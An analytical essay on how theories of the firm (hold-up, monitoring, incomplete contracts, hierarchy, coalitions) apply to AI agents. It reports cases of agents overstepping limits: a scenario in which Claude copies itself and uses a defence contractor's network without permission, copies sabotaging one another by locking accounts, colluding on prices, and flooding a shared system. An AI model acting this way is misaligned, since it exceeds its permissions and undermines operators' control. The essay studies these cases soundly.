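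Now suppose that the adapted machine could earn r with some other customer. The surplus from staying with the first customer is then 90 − r, and the supplier gets its outside option plus half of this:

r + (90 − r)/2 = 45 + r/2.

When r is 10, the supplier receives 50 and breaks even, so it will invest once the machine can earn about a ninth of its full value elsewhere. The problem can therefore disappear even if the specialised equipment is much less useful to other customers.

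The formula assumes that the machine can earn r while the two sides bargain. If the supplier can earn r only by ending the negotiations for good, standard bargaining theory suggests that r makes no difference until it exceeds 45, and the supplier wouldn't invest until r reached 50. AI agents fit the more favourable case quite well, because one copy can work for another customer while a second negotiates.

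Hold-up should hardly affect a coding agent if the 50 paid for general coding skill, because the agent can finish with one client and use that skill for another the same afternoon. But r is what the investment would earn elsewhere, not what the agent would earn. If the 50 paid for learning one client's peculiar accounting system, r is close to zero, however talented the agent is.

Klein and Wieczorek expect this kind of knowledge to be the main advantage of specialist agents. They describe agents that learn why particular contracts fail from a client's emails and old negotiations. But in the same paper they also expect clients to switch between agents instantly. Both expectations can't hold for the same agent unless the client can transfer its knowledge to the replacement.

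How easily a client can replace its supplier depends largely on who keeps the agent's records. If the client keeps them in a form that any agent can read, it can switch easily, and the supplier will hesitate to spend much on learning about the client. If the supplier keeps them, the client would have to start again with a new supplier, so the current one can raise its price.

Easy replacement can also make hold-up worse, because copying improves the client's alternatives as well as the supplier's. If the client could gain 20 without this supplier, the surplus falls to 70 − r and the supplier receives 35 + r/2, so it will invest only if r is at least 30.

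### Effort that nobody can see

When two people lift a heavy crate onto a truck, nobody can tell from the result how much each of them lifted. *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (Alchian and Demsetz, 1972) bases its explanation of firms on cases like this, which it calls team production. If pay doesn't follow effort, each person is tempted to let the other do the lifting. Its solution is for one member to specialise in monitoring the rest and to keep whatever is left after everyone else has been paid, which gives that member a reason to monitor carefully. In the model in *Monitoring in Teams* (Grosse, Putterman and Rockenbach, 2008), workers are rewarded for free riding without monitoring, but have a strong private reason to make an effort with it.

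Sharing the proceeds isn't enough. In a team of four that divides its output equally, one member could add $100 to the output with extra work that she would do only for at least $30. She would receive only $25 of the increase, so she doesn't do the work. The economist Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that if a team can see only its total output, no rule that always shares out all of it can solve this problem. Someone outside the team has to be able to take money away when the output falls short.

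This explanation applies only if individual effort is hard to observe and is a burden to the worker. Both conditions seem less likely to hold for AI agents. An operator can record everything an agent writes and every tool it uses, and an agent may not mind working.

Hadfield and Koh are less sure that this settles the question. People may find AI agents harder to control than human colleagues, and agents may be able to cheat in ways that people can't detect. Agents might be better at supervising one another than people are at supervising them, but that would still be monitoring, and someone would have to decide which agents do it.

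A record of an agent's work also doesn't show whether the agent could have done better. Effort still costs money, because it uses computing power that the agent's operator pays for. Shahidi and colleagues note that an agent's performance may depend on how much computing power it gets. A supplier who charges a fixed price can therefore make more money by giving the agent less computing power, and the customer may not notice. Skipping the working was profitable for the same reason in the arithmetic market described earlier.

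With AI agents, the agent's supplier may shirk rather than the agent itself. One remedy is for the customer to run the agent on its own machines and decide how much computing power to use. Preventing shirking would then still be a reason for firms to exist, but they would do it by controlling the agent's computing power.

### Who decides what the contract leaves out

Even long contracts leave some situations uncovered. The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore built a theory of firms on the question of who decides what happens in those situations. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant next to a coal mine. The two sign a long-term contract for coal that doesn't specify its ash content. Ten years later, high-ash coal turns out to be cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn. The mine can supply it without breaking the contract,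 and can demand a high price to stop. The plant can't easily switch to another mine because transporting the coal would cost too much.

According to the theory, ownership is the right to make the decisions that contracts leave open. If the plant buys the mine, it can order low-ash coal and replace a manager who refuses. It might then be willing to build next to the mine.

However, buying the mine gives its manager less reason to look for better ways to run it. A manager who owns her mine profits from any improvement. As an employee, she needs permission to try an idea, and the new owner can take some of the gains. Whether the plant should buy the mine depends on whose investment matters more and on whether anyone else can run the mine. If only she can run it, she can demand a large raise for switching to low-ash coal, and the plant has gained little by buying.

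AI agents could fill some of the gaps in contracts. In a coal contract, for example, an agent might list every known impurity. But in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a published comment on Hadfield and Koh, Bryan (2025) asks who would sign a 20,000-page contract that no person can understand, and whether the signer should be liable for it. An agent also can't list problems that nobody has thought of. Contracts will probably get longer but still have gaps.

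The role of the worker changes more. Alchian and Demsetz thought employers had no special authority, since an employer can only fire or sue a worker, and a customer can likewise stop buying from a grocer or sue him. In Hart's theory, the two cases differ in who keeps the assets. An employer who fires a secretary keeps the office and the files, but when a customer leaves a grocer, the grocer keeps the shop.

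A company that rents an AI agent over the internet is like a grocer's customer. When it cancels, the provider keeps the model, the machines and perhaps the agent's memory of the company's business. But a company that runs its own copy of the model on its own machines is in a stronger position than any employer, because it owns the worker as well as the machines. Coase pointed out that an employment contract with no limits on the employer's power would be voluntary slavery, and void. An owner needs no such contract with an AI agent, so the agent can't demand more pay when the owner changes its task.

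Common ownership also has a smaller drawback when the manager is an AI agent that doesn't work for reward, because it has no profits whose loss could discourage it. The human developers who improve the agent still need a reason to do so, and an independent agent with its own goals might behave much like the mine's manager. But Hart's theory gives a stronger reason for common ownership when the managers are ordinary AI delegates than when they are people.

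Better monitoring can have the same effect, as a VoxEU article on Hart's work explains with the example of trucks. A driver who owns his truck has good reason to look after it. Once an on-board computer can record how he drives, the trucking company no longer needs to rely on that incentive, and the theory implies that the company should own the truck. The article adds that control matters little if contracts have no important gaps and neither side depends on the other. Being able to shop around is then more valuable. This fits a company that wants an agent to translate a few letters better than one that wants an agent to run its warehouse.

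### Why reorganisation may be slow

Bryan thinks firms could take many years to change, because they depend on routines, reputations and informal understandings that developed around human workers. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that engineers will solve two technical problems: explaining a task to an agent and making sure it really tries to do it. Even then, the agent must deal with other agents, get information from people who may not want to give it, and win the acceptance of customers, suppliers and regulators.

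For example, a carmaker might ask an agent to find a new supplier for a part. To choose well, the agent needs to know how much the part would improve production. A worker on the assembly line may understate the benefit so that his boss won't expect more from him. Managers whose careers depend on the choice will also try to influence it.

Bryan compares this with farming in 1885, when Edison was already selling electricity in New York and the first cars were about to appear. A farmer could have predicted electric light in the kitchen and a quicker drive to market. The larger benefits came from tractors and electric water pumps, and most farmers still had few of these thirty years later. Tractors needed new ploughs, larger farms, grain silos and mechanics.

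Informal agreements may be especially slow to replace. Many business partners rely on them when a contract runs out, because each side wants the relationship to continue. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which learning programs cooperated better once they could write formal contracts. But Hadfield and Koh also note that informal agreements usually work because one side can compensate the other with money, while developers tend to train agents for narrow goals, such as serving as many customers as possible.

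The evidence since Bryan wrote is consistent with a delay. He cited an estimate that the best models could handle tasks of about two hours in mid-2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) found that the leading model could handle tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours or more. Yet agents still make only a tiny share of online purchases. This must be partly because they shop badly, so their small share isn't a clean test of Bryan's view.

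New companies can avoid some of the delay, since they have no old routines to change. Shahidi and colleagues expect some markets to be designed for agents from the beginning. But even a new company needs customers and regulators to accept its agents. Bryan's argument is a good reason to expect existing firms to last for some time, but it doesn't show that anyone would need to invent firms if agents had always done the work.

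### What firms would still own

Firms exist partly because of human limits, and these reasons for them weaken most with AI agents. Agents can search and negotiate cheaply, and they need not dislike work. Hold-up is also less of a problem when an investment is useful to many customers. Ownership will still matter because contracts will have gaps and some assets will be scarce.

Hart and Moore's theory also suggests that one owner should hold the assets that work best together, and that assets should belong to people who can't be replaced. An AI agent that its owner can copy at will is about as replaceable as a worker can be. Computing power is much harder to replace because it stays scarce.

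Suppose a company spends 50 on fitting its software to one provider's machines. If the software would run almost as well on other machines, r is high and the company can safely rent. If it runs only on that provider's machines, r is near zero, and the company has a reason to buy its own. Data raises a similar problem. A hospital's patient records may be essential for training a medical agent, and no one else can supply the same ones. But data is easier to copy than a chip, so the hospital may have to run the agent on its own premises to keep control of the records.

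An independent agent would face the same choice. Coase mentions weavers in Lancashire who could rent a workshop and power, and get looms and yarn on credit. An agent could run a business in much the same way on rented computing power, without owning a firm or belonging to one, as long as it had several providers to choose from.

Firms may also survive because someone has to answer for mistakes. *Going Headless?* (2026) predicts that when agents can cheaply assemble services from separate sellers, customers will pay mainly for the parts that remain hard to assemble. Responsibility may be one of those parts. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that work an organisation uses may need someone to defend it and stand behind it, and that comparing transaction costs doesn't show who that is when several parties contributed. If five agents from five sellers prepare a company's accounts, the company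 will want someone it can sue, preferably someone able to pay damages, which an agent with no money could not do.

A firm in an economy of AI agents might therefore have very few employees. It would consist largely of machines, data and legal responsibility, and would direct its agents without having to hire them.

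## What limits a firm's size when its workers can be copied

According to the business historian Alfred Chandler, the United States had no middle managers in 1840. Owners mostly ran their own businesses and knew the people who worked for them. Railways could not be run this way. After two passenger trains collided head-on in Massachusetts in 1841, the Western Railroad split its line into divisions, each with managers who reported to a head office. By the 1920s General Motors had many layers of managers and separate divisions for brands such as Chevrolet and Cadillac. Chandler thought such hierarchies spread because they coordinated a fast flow of goods better than a chain of independent traders could.

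Yet no firm has taken over the economy. Walmart, the world's largest private employer, employs about two million people, fewer than one in a thousand of the world's workers. Canbäck's *Limits of Firm Size* argues that if size had no drawbacks, only one firm would eventually be left. The economist George Stigler pointed out that small companies would soon disappear if size were a great advantage. Neither is happening, which is part of why Hanson expects AI services to come from many firms too.

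*Efficient Size and Firm Concentration* (2005), a set of reading notes, cites evidence that firms of very different sizes in the same industry are about equally efficient. It adds that General Motors, one of Chandler's main examples, had been in trouble since at least the 1940s, possibly because its organisation had become rigid.

### Loss of control

A growing firm can buy more land and machines, but the people at the top can't pay attention to everything. They have to work through other managers. The best-known model of what goes wrong comes from Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). Each manager who passes on an instruction misunderstands some of it or quietly changes it. If each level passes on a share a faithfully, the share that survives n levels is

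aⁿ.

With four levels, about 66 per cent survives when a is 0.9, and about 96 per cent when a is 0.99.

Suppose a worker who followed the head office's wishes exactly would produce $100 a day, and the wage is $60. If a is 0.9, the worker produces about $66 at the end of four levels but only $59 at the end of five, so the firm should stop at four. With ten people under each manager, that means 10,000 workers. If a is 0.99, the firm could add 50 levels before a worker cost more than he produced. Ten people under each manager would then give more workers than there are people on Earth, so loss of control would no longer limit the firm at all. (This leaves out the managers' own wages.)

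A firm can also reduce the loss by having fewer levels. If each manager could direct a hundred people, 10,000 workers would need only two levels, and 81 per cent of an instruction would survive even if *a* were 0.9. Klein and Wieczorek cite research in which software took over routine supervision and managers could oversee larger teams just as well as before.

Copies of one AI model will probably lose less of a clear instruction as it passes from level to level, because they tend to read it in the same way. But if the instruction is ambiguous, the first copy may choose the wrong reading, and the others will then pass it on unchanged. Changing the number of levels or improving communication between them does not affect this kind of error.

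Canbäck's thesis, *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (2002), tests four drawbacks of size taken from Williamson. In a very large firm, communication gets garbled, employees feel less committed, their pay follows their own results less closely, and senior managers lose touch with the outside world. An AI agent that needs neither commitment nor pay avoids two of these drawbacks, but copying agents does not keep senior managers in touch with the outside world.

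### Who needs to know what

In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano gave another explanation of hierarchies. In his model, managers exist mainly to answer the questions their workers can't.

If each worker at a help desk receives ten questions a day, answers nine and passes one to an expert who needs half an hour for it, the expert can support 16 workers in an eight-hour day. Training the workers to answer half of the questions they now pass on would let her support 32. Halving the time she needs for each question would do the same, but the company would then have less reason to train its workers, because each question they passed on would take less of her time. Workers would therefore decide more for themselves if the company trained them, but less if the expert became faster.

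*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) summarises Garicano's result as showing that such hierarchies are best when the work needs tacit knowledge, which people can't write down. If the expert could put everything she knows into a manual, the workers could simply read it.

Copying an AI agent also copies its know-how, including what was never written down. This seems to remove the reason for the hierarchy, since every worker could be the expert. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) reaches this result in a formal model of people who work with AI. If the AI handles a large enough share of problems and makes few enough errors, the hierarchy collapses into a single layer of workers who know everything they need. Before AI is that capable, improving it can at first reduce the number of workers each manager supports. One likely reason is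 that workers finish easy cases faster, so they reach hard ones more often and ask more questions.

For a firm made only of agents, the collapse is less certain, because a more knowledgeable model usually costs more to run. Say a small model answers 90 per cent of questions at 1 cent each, and a large one answers all of them at 20 cents each. Sending every question to the large model costs 20 cents per question. Starting with the small model and passing on what it can't answer costs 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 cents. So the firm keeps its hierarchy, in order to save computing power and not training. (The small model has to recognise what it can't answer, which language models don't always do.)

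### The argument that AI favours larger firms

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper, for example, knows better than any planner which customers are loyal to peppermint ice cream. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this objection to central planning, for firms as well as for whole economies.

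They build on Hart and Moore's theory of ownership. Imagine two cafés, each with its own manager. Either a head office owns both, or each manager owns hers. Let λ be the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when the head office runs the two together. Let α be the share of a manager's contribution that she could still produce without the head office. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, a manager's incentive to make an effort is proportional to λ/6 under common ownership and to 1/6 + α/2 if she owns her café. The head office has at least as much incentive when it owns both, so common ownership is certain to be better if

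λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, it is enough for coordination to make the managers' effort over 60 per cent more valuable.

This changes if the manager alone knows what the neighbourhood likes to eat and can't pass that knowledge on. The café is then worth nothing to the head office without her, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that she should own it. Their proof restates Hayek's argument in terms of ownership. They think AI is making such knowledge transferable by extracting it from sales records, transcripts and recordings of experts at work. Once the knowledge can be transferred, the formula above applies again.

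Hayek's planner would also have had too much to read. For N cafés and a head office that can keep track of only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, a head office that can follow only ten of them needs λ to be above 12, which is hardly realistic. The threshold falls to 2.4 if it can follow fifty cafés and to 1.2 if it can follow all of them. AI raises K, the number of cafés the head office can follow, because a model can read hundreds of pages at once and look up the rest.

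The algebra is sound, but it doesn't show that knowledge will flow to the centre. As Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge, the head office's knowledge can also move outwards, and an independent café might use it to do what only a chain could do before. They think centralisation will usually prevail where the parts of a business depend heavily on one another. They also expect some decisions to stay local, such as those that involve rare cases with little data or can't wait for a signal from the centre. A message can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to make urgent decisions itself.

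As with Hart's coal mine, the case for common ownership is stronger if the manager is an AI agent that needs no reward. The term α/2 then drops out, and any gain from coordination is enough to justify common ownership.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their evidence begins with the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose head office used software in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff decided what each one stocked. The numbers point the same way:

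| Measure in the United States | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the four largest firms in retail | Under 15 per cent (1970s) | Over 40 per cent (2025) |
| Share of retail spending that goes to retailers with fewer than 100 employees | Over half (1982) | About a quarter (2017) |
| Share of the ten largest companies in total stock market value | About 19 per cent (2010) | About 38 per cent (2025) |

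Nearly all of this happened before anyone used AI agents, so it is evidence about computers in general. Stock market value also measures the profits investors expect, not the size of an organisation. Firms that spent heavily on information technology grew mainly in sales rather than headcount. AI could make these measures diverge further. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicts billion-dollar companies with one employee.

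### Copied managers

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) goes further in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines that AI can do anything a person can, and that Google replaces its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies could review every piece of code and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" would absorb what they learn, and Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing power for the mega-Sundar's decisions. In the models above, *a* would be almost 1, *K* would be as large as the supply of chips allowed, and tacit knowledge would be as easy to copy as a file.

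Patel also borrows the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen's answer is that companies are made up of people, who can't be copied. A company made up of software could copy a whole successful team and set it to work on a thousand projects.

Patel concludes that firms will probably become much larger, though he gives only a 25 per cent chance that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work. The essay's boldest assumption is that the copies would all want what is best for Google. He sees a conflict of interest only between the AI managers, who know everything about the firm, and the shareholders, who know almost nothing.

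Hadfield and Koh add that agents produce training data as they work, which can improve every other copy in the firm. They also describe a model in which firms merge or split depending on the cost of keeping different skills together. As AI lowers that cost and different markets come to need similar skills, the economy can shift suddenly from many specialised firms to a few that operate in many industries. These firms need not be monopolies, since each could face strong rivals in every industry it enters.

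But copying alone doesn't favour large firms. If anyone can rent the same model, a company of three people can have the same experts as Google. Patel argues that private knowledge would become the main advantage. General Motors could hire or clone engineers as good as Tesla's, but it couldn't get Tesla's records of millions of hours of driving. The case for giant firms therefore depends more on exclusive data and computing power than on copying.

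### How well teams of agents work together so far

Patel writes that copies would almost never miscommunicate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) gives a less favorable account.

In one experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and identical instructions to search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, other agents worked independently, each on a part of the code that the researchers had assigned to it. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the results were:

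| | Coordinated agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | About 10 | About 3 |

The independent agents had to search within the core directories, but roughly half of the flaws that the coordinated agents found lay elsewhere. Counting those flaws makes the coordinated agents seem three times as efficient. Without them, the coordinated agents found about 5 flaws per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so each method found some that the other missed.

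The coordinated agents built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. They could also choose where to look, which may have helped as much as talking to one another. A fairer test would let the independent agents choose too, and give both groups the same number of tokens. The model also made a large difference, since a coordinated group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

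Searching for flaws is easy to divide up, because one agent's failure doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic's other experiment was closer to the work of a firm. Groups of agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game for the web. Some groups were told only to form teams and cooperate. Others received a list of teams to form, such as programmers, artists and play testers. In the remaining groups, one agent was the CEO and the others had to take assignments from it.

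The form of organisation made little difference, and all the games were bad. They didn't run at human speed, and their controls were baffling. This is weak evidence that hierarchy is useless to agents, because the benefits of better organisation are hard to see when every product fails. The CEO's authority also came from a line in the instructions, and Anthropic mentions no means of enforcing it, such as the power to cut off a disobedient agent.

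The number of agents mattered more. As groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, a smaller share of their proposed changes made it into the shared program. Eighty agents running on Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes, which often conflicted, and completed few of them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this problem mainly by keeping to their own files and hardly working together. Only agents running on the newest model, Sonnet 5, worked together and had a high share of their changes accepted. The agents did run into a limit on group size, but newer models seem to be raising it.

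Anthropic also tested whether groups of four agents could pool what their members knew. Each group had to make a choice, such as whom to hire, and some of the decisive facts were known to only one member. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Like people, the agents in groups kept quiet about what only they knew, or gave way once the others agreed. A head office made of copies would need to overcome this before it could use local knowledge as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect.

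### Copies make the same mistakes

If 100 workers each handle one order a day, and each independently gets 1 per cent of orders wrong, they make an average of one mistake a day. If they are replaced by 100 copies that all go wrong together on 1 per cent of days, the average is still one mistake a day, but every order is wrong on about one day in 100 and none is wrong on the other days.

If the firm can survive at most ten mistakes in a day, the human workers will ruin it on fewer than one day in 100 million, while the copies will ruin it on about one day in 100.

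Copying workers also makes checking less effective. If a worker makes errors 1 time in 100, an independent checker who misses 1 per cent of them reduces the error rate to 1 in 10,000. The rate stays at 1 in 100 if the checker is a copy that is wrong whenever the worker is.

Shared mistakes aren't always worse than independent ones, though. If each worker makes one part of a machine that needs all 100 parts, the independent workers produce a working machine on about 37 per cent of days, and the copies on 99 per cent. Copies are dangerous to a firm that can survive a few failures but not many at once, such as a bank or an insurer.

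Real copies lie somewhere between these extremes, because they work on different tasks and see different information. Statisticians measure how far errors coincide by a correlation r, which is 0 for independent workers and 1 for workers who always err together. The average result of N workers is then only as steady as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. If r is 0.1, a thousand copies are about as steady as ten independent workers. Making more copies hardly helps, since no number of them would be as steady as eleven.

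Anthropic's experiments suggest that r can be quite high. When 30 agents on one model started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the program. In another test, agents sharing a system with limited capacity each tried to get ahead by requesting access up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic expects less uniformity in ordinary use, where agents have different histories and run on different companies' models.

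Shared mistakes are a reason to mix models, but they limit the size of firms only if mixing is harder inside one firm than in a market. A hundred small firms that all rent the same model will make the same mistakes as one large firm that runs a hundred copies of it. Hadfield and Koh warn of errors that coincide between firms as well as within them. A large firm could also rent models from several developers and have them check one another.

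### Computing power and competition inside the firm

Communication can take up much of the computing power that copies use. Anthropic notes that passing on information takes an agent about as much computing power as acting on it. If 45 agents each write a 1,000-token report and read everyone else's, they write 45,000 tokens and read about 2 million. Ten times as many agents would write ten times as much and read about a hundred times as much, roughly 200 million tokens. A firm can avoid this by having a few agents summarise the reports for the rest, but this reintroduces managers and loses some information.

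Scarce computing power limits the total number of copies in the economy, but one firm could still run most of them. A firm that has to rent its chips will drive up the rental price as it expands, while a firm that owns its chips can keep growing.

Patel doubts that one giant firm will take over everything, mainly because plans need an outside test. A firm in a market learns from its profits and losses whether its plans work. The more of the economy it absorbs, the fewer rivals it has to compare itself with, and its internal measures of success can drift from what customers want. He suggests that a firm could imitate the market by giving more computing power to the departments that perform best.

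Such a contest works only if the departments try different things, and copies of one manager may all propose the same plan. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program, even though they could talk to one another. Those with similar projects also ran into similar failures. A firm could give its departments different models or information, but it would then lose some of the "single coherent vision" that Patel counts as an advantage of copying.

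Klein and Wieczorek see a related problem in fields where knowledge changes quickly. Larger firms have more old systems that depend on one another, so the cost of keeping them up to date grows faster than the firm does. Coding agents may reduce this cost, but a firm still has to notice that its knowledge is out of date, and it usually does so because of its competitors.

### Whether a thousand copies are one party or many

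Much of the argument for giant firms depends on the assumption that copies act as one. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) examines this assumption as a legal problem. In its opening story, someone lets Claude improve a slow internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents from several other companies, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. It is unclear whether the eighteen Claudes count as one culprit or eighteen.

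Arbel and colleagues propose to count agents by their goals. They compare two copies to identical twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose that Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law should treat the two as separate. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly take the blame while Betty carries on. The law should then treat them as one and punish both.

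By this standard, having the same model isn't enough. Two copies may both have the goal "I must be the one who helps the user", and only one can succeed. They may also have different orders. Anthropic had three copies of one model rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language and without knowing about the others. With every model tested, the copies soon began to sabotage one another, for instance by locking each other's accounts. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of these conflicts ended in a truce, but with two older models, most ended by force or not at all. Copies can also cooperate when they are supposed to compete, as they did in a pricing experiment by Anthropic.

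Since nobody can yet read an agent's goals directly, Arbel and colleagues want the law to create a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run. An A-corp could own money and computing power, sign contracts and be sued. Every official act would need the A-corp's digital certificate. The agents running an A-corp would have good reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, because others might waste its resources or get it sued. A-corps whose agents chose badly would run out of money. The survivors would each have fairly consistent goals, and a court could treat each as a single party.

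Competition might well have this effect eventually, but a careless A-corp could do a lot of damage before it went bankrupt. The agents in charge would also have to judge other agents' goals from their behaviour, which Arbel and colleagues admit can mislead. People already hide behind layers of subsidiaries, so an owner might spread one group of copies over a thousand A-corps, each with too little money to pay for the harm it causes. Limiting this would require rules about who may own an A-corp and how much money it must hold.

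How large a firm can grow by copying its workers depends on what the copies are trying to achieve. If they all pursue the firm's goal, adding another thousand creates no new conflicts of interest, and the remaining limits are shared mistakes, computing power and the lack of an outside test. If each copy pursues its own department's target, the firm contains a thousand separate interests, and its managers lose control much as human managers do. Independent agents with their own goals could leave such a firm if they had computing power elsewhere, so it would last only as long as no group of them could do better by leaving, like any other coalition.

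## Which coalitions form and hold together

A coalition differs from a firm in that its members keep their own assets and can take them when they leave. Fishermen who share a bay, for example, may agree not to fish there in spring so that the fish can breed. Each still owns his boat, sells his own catch and could break the agreement on any night. If one company owned all the boats, it could keep them in harbour.

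Copies of an AI agent that all pursue one goal count as a single party, not a coalition. Independent agents with different goals can form a coalition, and so can delegates that work for different principals.

### Three ways to divide 100

Whether a coalition lasts depends on what its members could get elsewhere, alone or in groups. Economists call a division of the joint gain stable if no subgroup could do better by leaving, and they call the set of these divisions the core. Three games show how much the core depends on who needs whom. In each, agents A, B and C can earn 100 together.

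Suppose three agents, A, B and C, decide by majority vote who gets a block of computing time worth 100, so any two of them can take all of it. If A and B split it equally, C can offer B 60 and keep 40. A can then offer C 50, and the bidding continues. No division stops it, because each pair would need at least 100 between them to have no reason to leave. The three pairs' demands add up to 300, which counts each agent twice, so the agents would need 150 in total. They have only 100, so the core, the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving, is empty.

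The problem disappears if two agents can earn only 60 without the third. An equal split among all three is then stable, because it gives any two of them about 67 together.

**One agent is essential.** A owns the only computer, and either B or C can supply the program. A and either partner can earn 100 together, but B and C earn nothing without A. If A offers B 10, C will offer to do the job for 5, and B will then do it for 2. In the core, A and B must get 100 between them, which leaves nothing for C, and the same argument for A and C leaves nothing for B. So A gets everything, even though the program is as necessary as the computer.

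**The weak agents bargain together.** If B and C agree that neither will work without the other's consent, A can earn nothing unless both consent. Any split between A and the pair is then in the core. An equal split gives the pair 50, or 25 each.

However, A can still offer B 30 to break the agreement. B would gain 5, C would lose 25, and A would keep 70. If ten agents shared the 50, each would have only 5, so A could tempt one of them with 6. A pact among weak parties is therefore worth a lot to them as a group, but it needs something to keep each member from accepting such an offer.

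### Why small groups organise more easily

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, especially in large groups. Suppose a complaint to a regulator costs 30 and brings a group 120 in benefits, which members share equally whether or not they helped pay. In a group of three, each member gains 40, so any one of them would pay for the complaint alone. In a group of twelve, each gains only 10, so nobody would pay for it alone, and each would prefer that the others paid.

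Small groups find it easier to meet and to notice who hasn't contributed. Olson thought that large groups usually need to compel people to contribute or offer them a private reward, such as insurance that a trade union sells only to its members.

AI agents make it much easier to find the other members and check who has paid, but they don't increase anyone's share of the benefit. Conditional promises could help more. Each of the twelve can promise to pay 2.50 if the other eleven promise the same, so a member who refuses saves 2.50 but loses 10. Crowdfunding sites already let people make such promises, and agents could make them for purchases far too small to be worth a person's attention. But if all twelve must promise, one stubborn member can block the complaint, and if eleven are enough, each member would rather let the others pay.

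Agents with the same goal may not need such promises. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) mentions reports that some agents ended their own runs to get information for others during the attack on Hugging Face. This makes sense if the agents cared only that one of them succeeded, though it looks irrational for a selfish agent. It is a single incident, and nobody knows how often agents would do the same when their principals are rivals.

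### Shared reports of cheating

A well-known historical example of a coalition without a boss is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents in distant ports, and an agent in Sicily could easily lie about the price he got for a shipment of flax. The economic historian Avner Greif studied the merchants' letters and concluded that they told one another about dishonest agents, and that all of them then refused to hire those agents.

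Suppose an agent can steal 100 from a merchant, and future business with each merchant is worth 20 to him. If only the victim stops dealing with him, he comes out 80 ahead. If eight merchants stop, he loses 160 in future business and ends up 60 worse off than if he had stayed honest.

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed Greif's account in 2012, arguing that the letters contain little evidence of collective boycotts and that the traders also used courts. If they are right, the coalition depended more on outside enforcement than Greif thought, so it is a weaker precedent for agents without access to courts.

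A merchants' boycott of a cheat works only if reports of the cheating are true and reach the other merchants, if future business matters to the cheat, and if he can't come back under another name. AI agents can send reports instantly, but their operators can also open a new account after each theft. The boycott would have to apply to the operator behind the account, or newcomers would have to leave a deposit larger than what they could steal. One operator can also use a thousand accounts to falsely accuse an honest rival.

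### Fear of the next betrayal

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2008) models coalitions whose members might turn on each other. Each player has some power, and any group with more than half of the total can expel the rest and divide the available resources. But nobody can make a binding promise about what happens afterwards.

If three players have powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two are strong enough together to expel the third and take everything. But the stronger of those two could then expel the weaker. The weaker one foresees this and refuses to join, so all three survive.

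If a fourth player with a power of 10 joins, the other three expel him, although he is by far the strongest. They have a combined power of 12, and they already know that none of them will dare to attack another once he is gone.

This protection depends on the two stronger players distrusting each other. If the players with powers of 4 and 5 could make a binding promise never to betray each other, they could safely expel the player with 3. All three players would then be in the same position as the agents in the game where any pair can earn 100. So a technology that makes promises easier to keep can hurt whoever those promises leave out.

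### What readable code changes

AI agents may be better than people at committing themselves, because they can show each other some of their code or reasoning. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists this possibility as an open problem.

The theory starts from the prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives the example of two programmers who each decide whether to let the public use their disk space. Here are some possible payoffs, with A's first:

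| | B shares | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A refuses** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by refusing, whether B cooperates (5 instead of 3) or refuses (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B. If they meet only once and choose separately, both refuse and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by cooperating.

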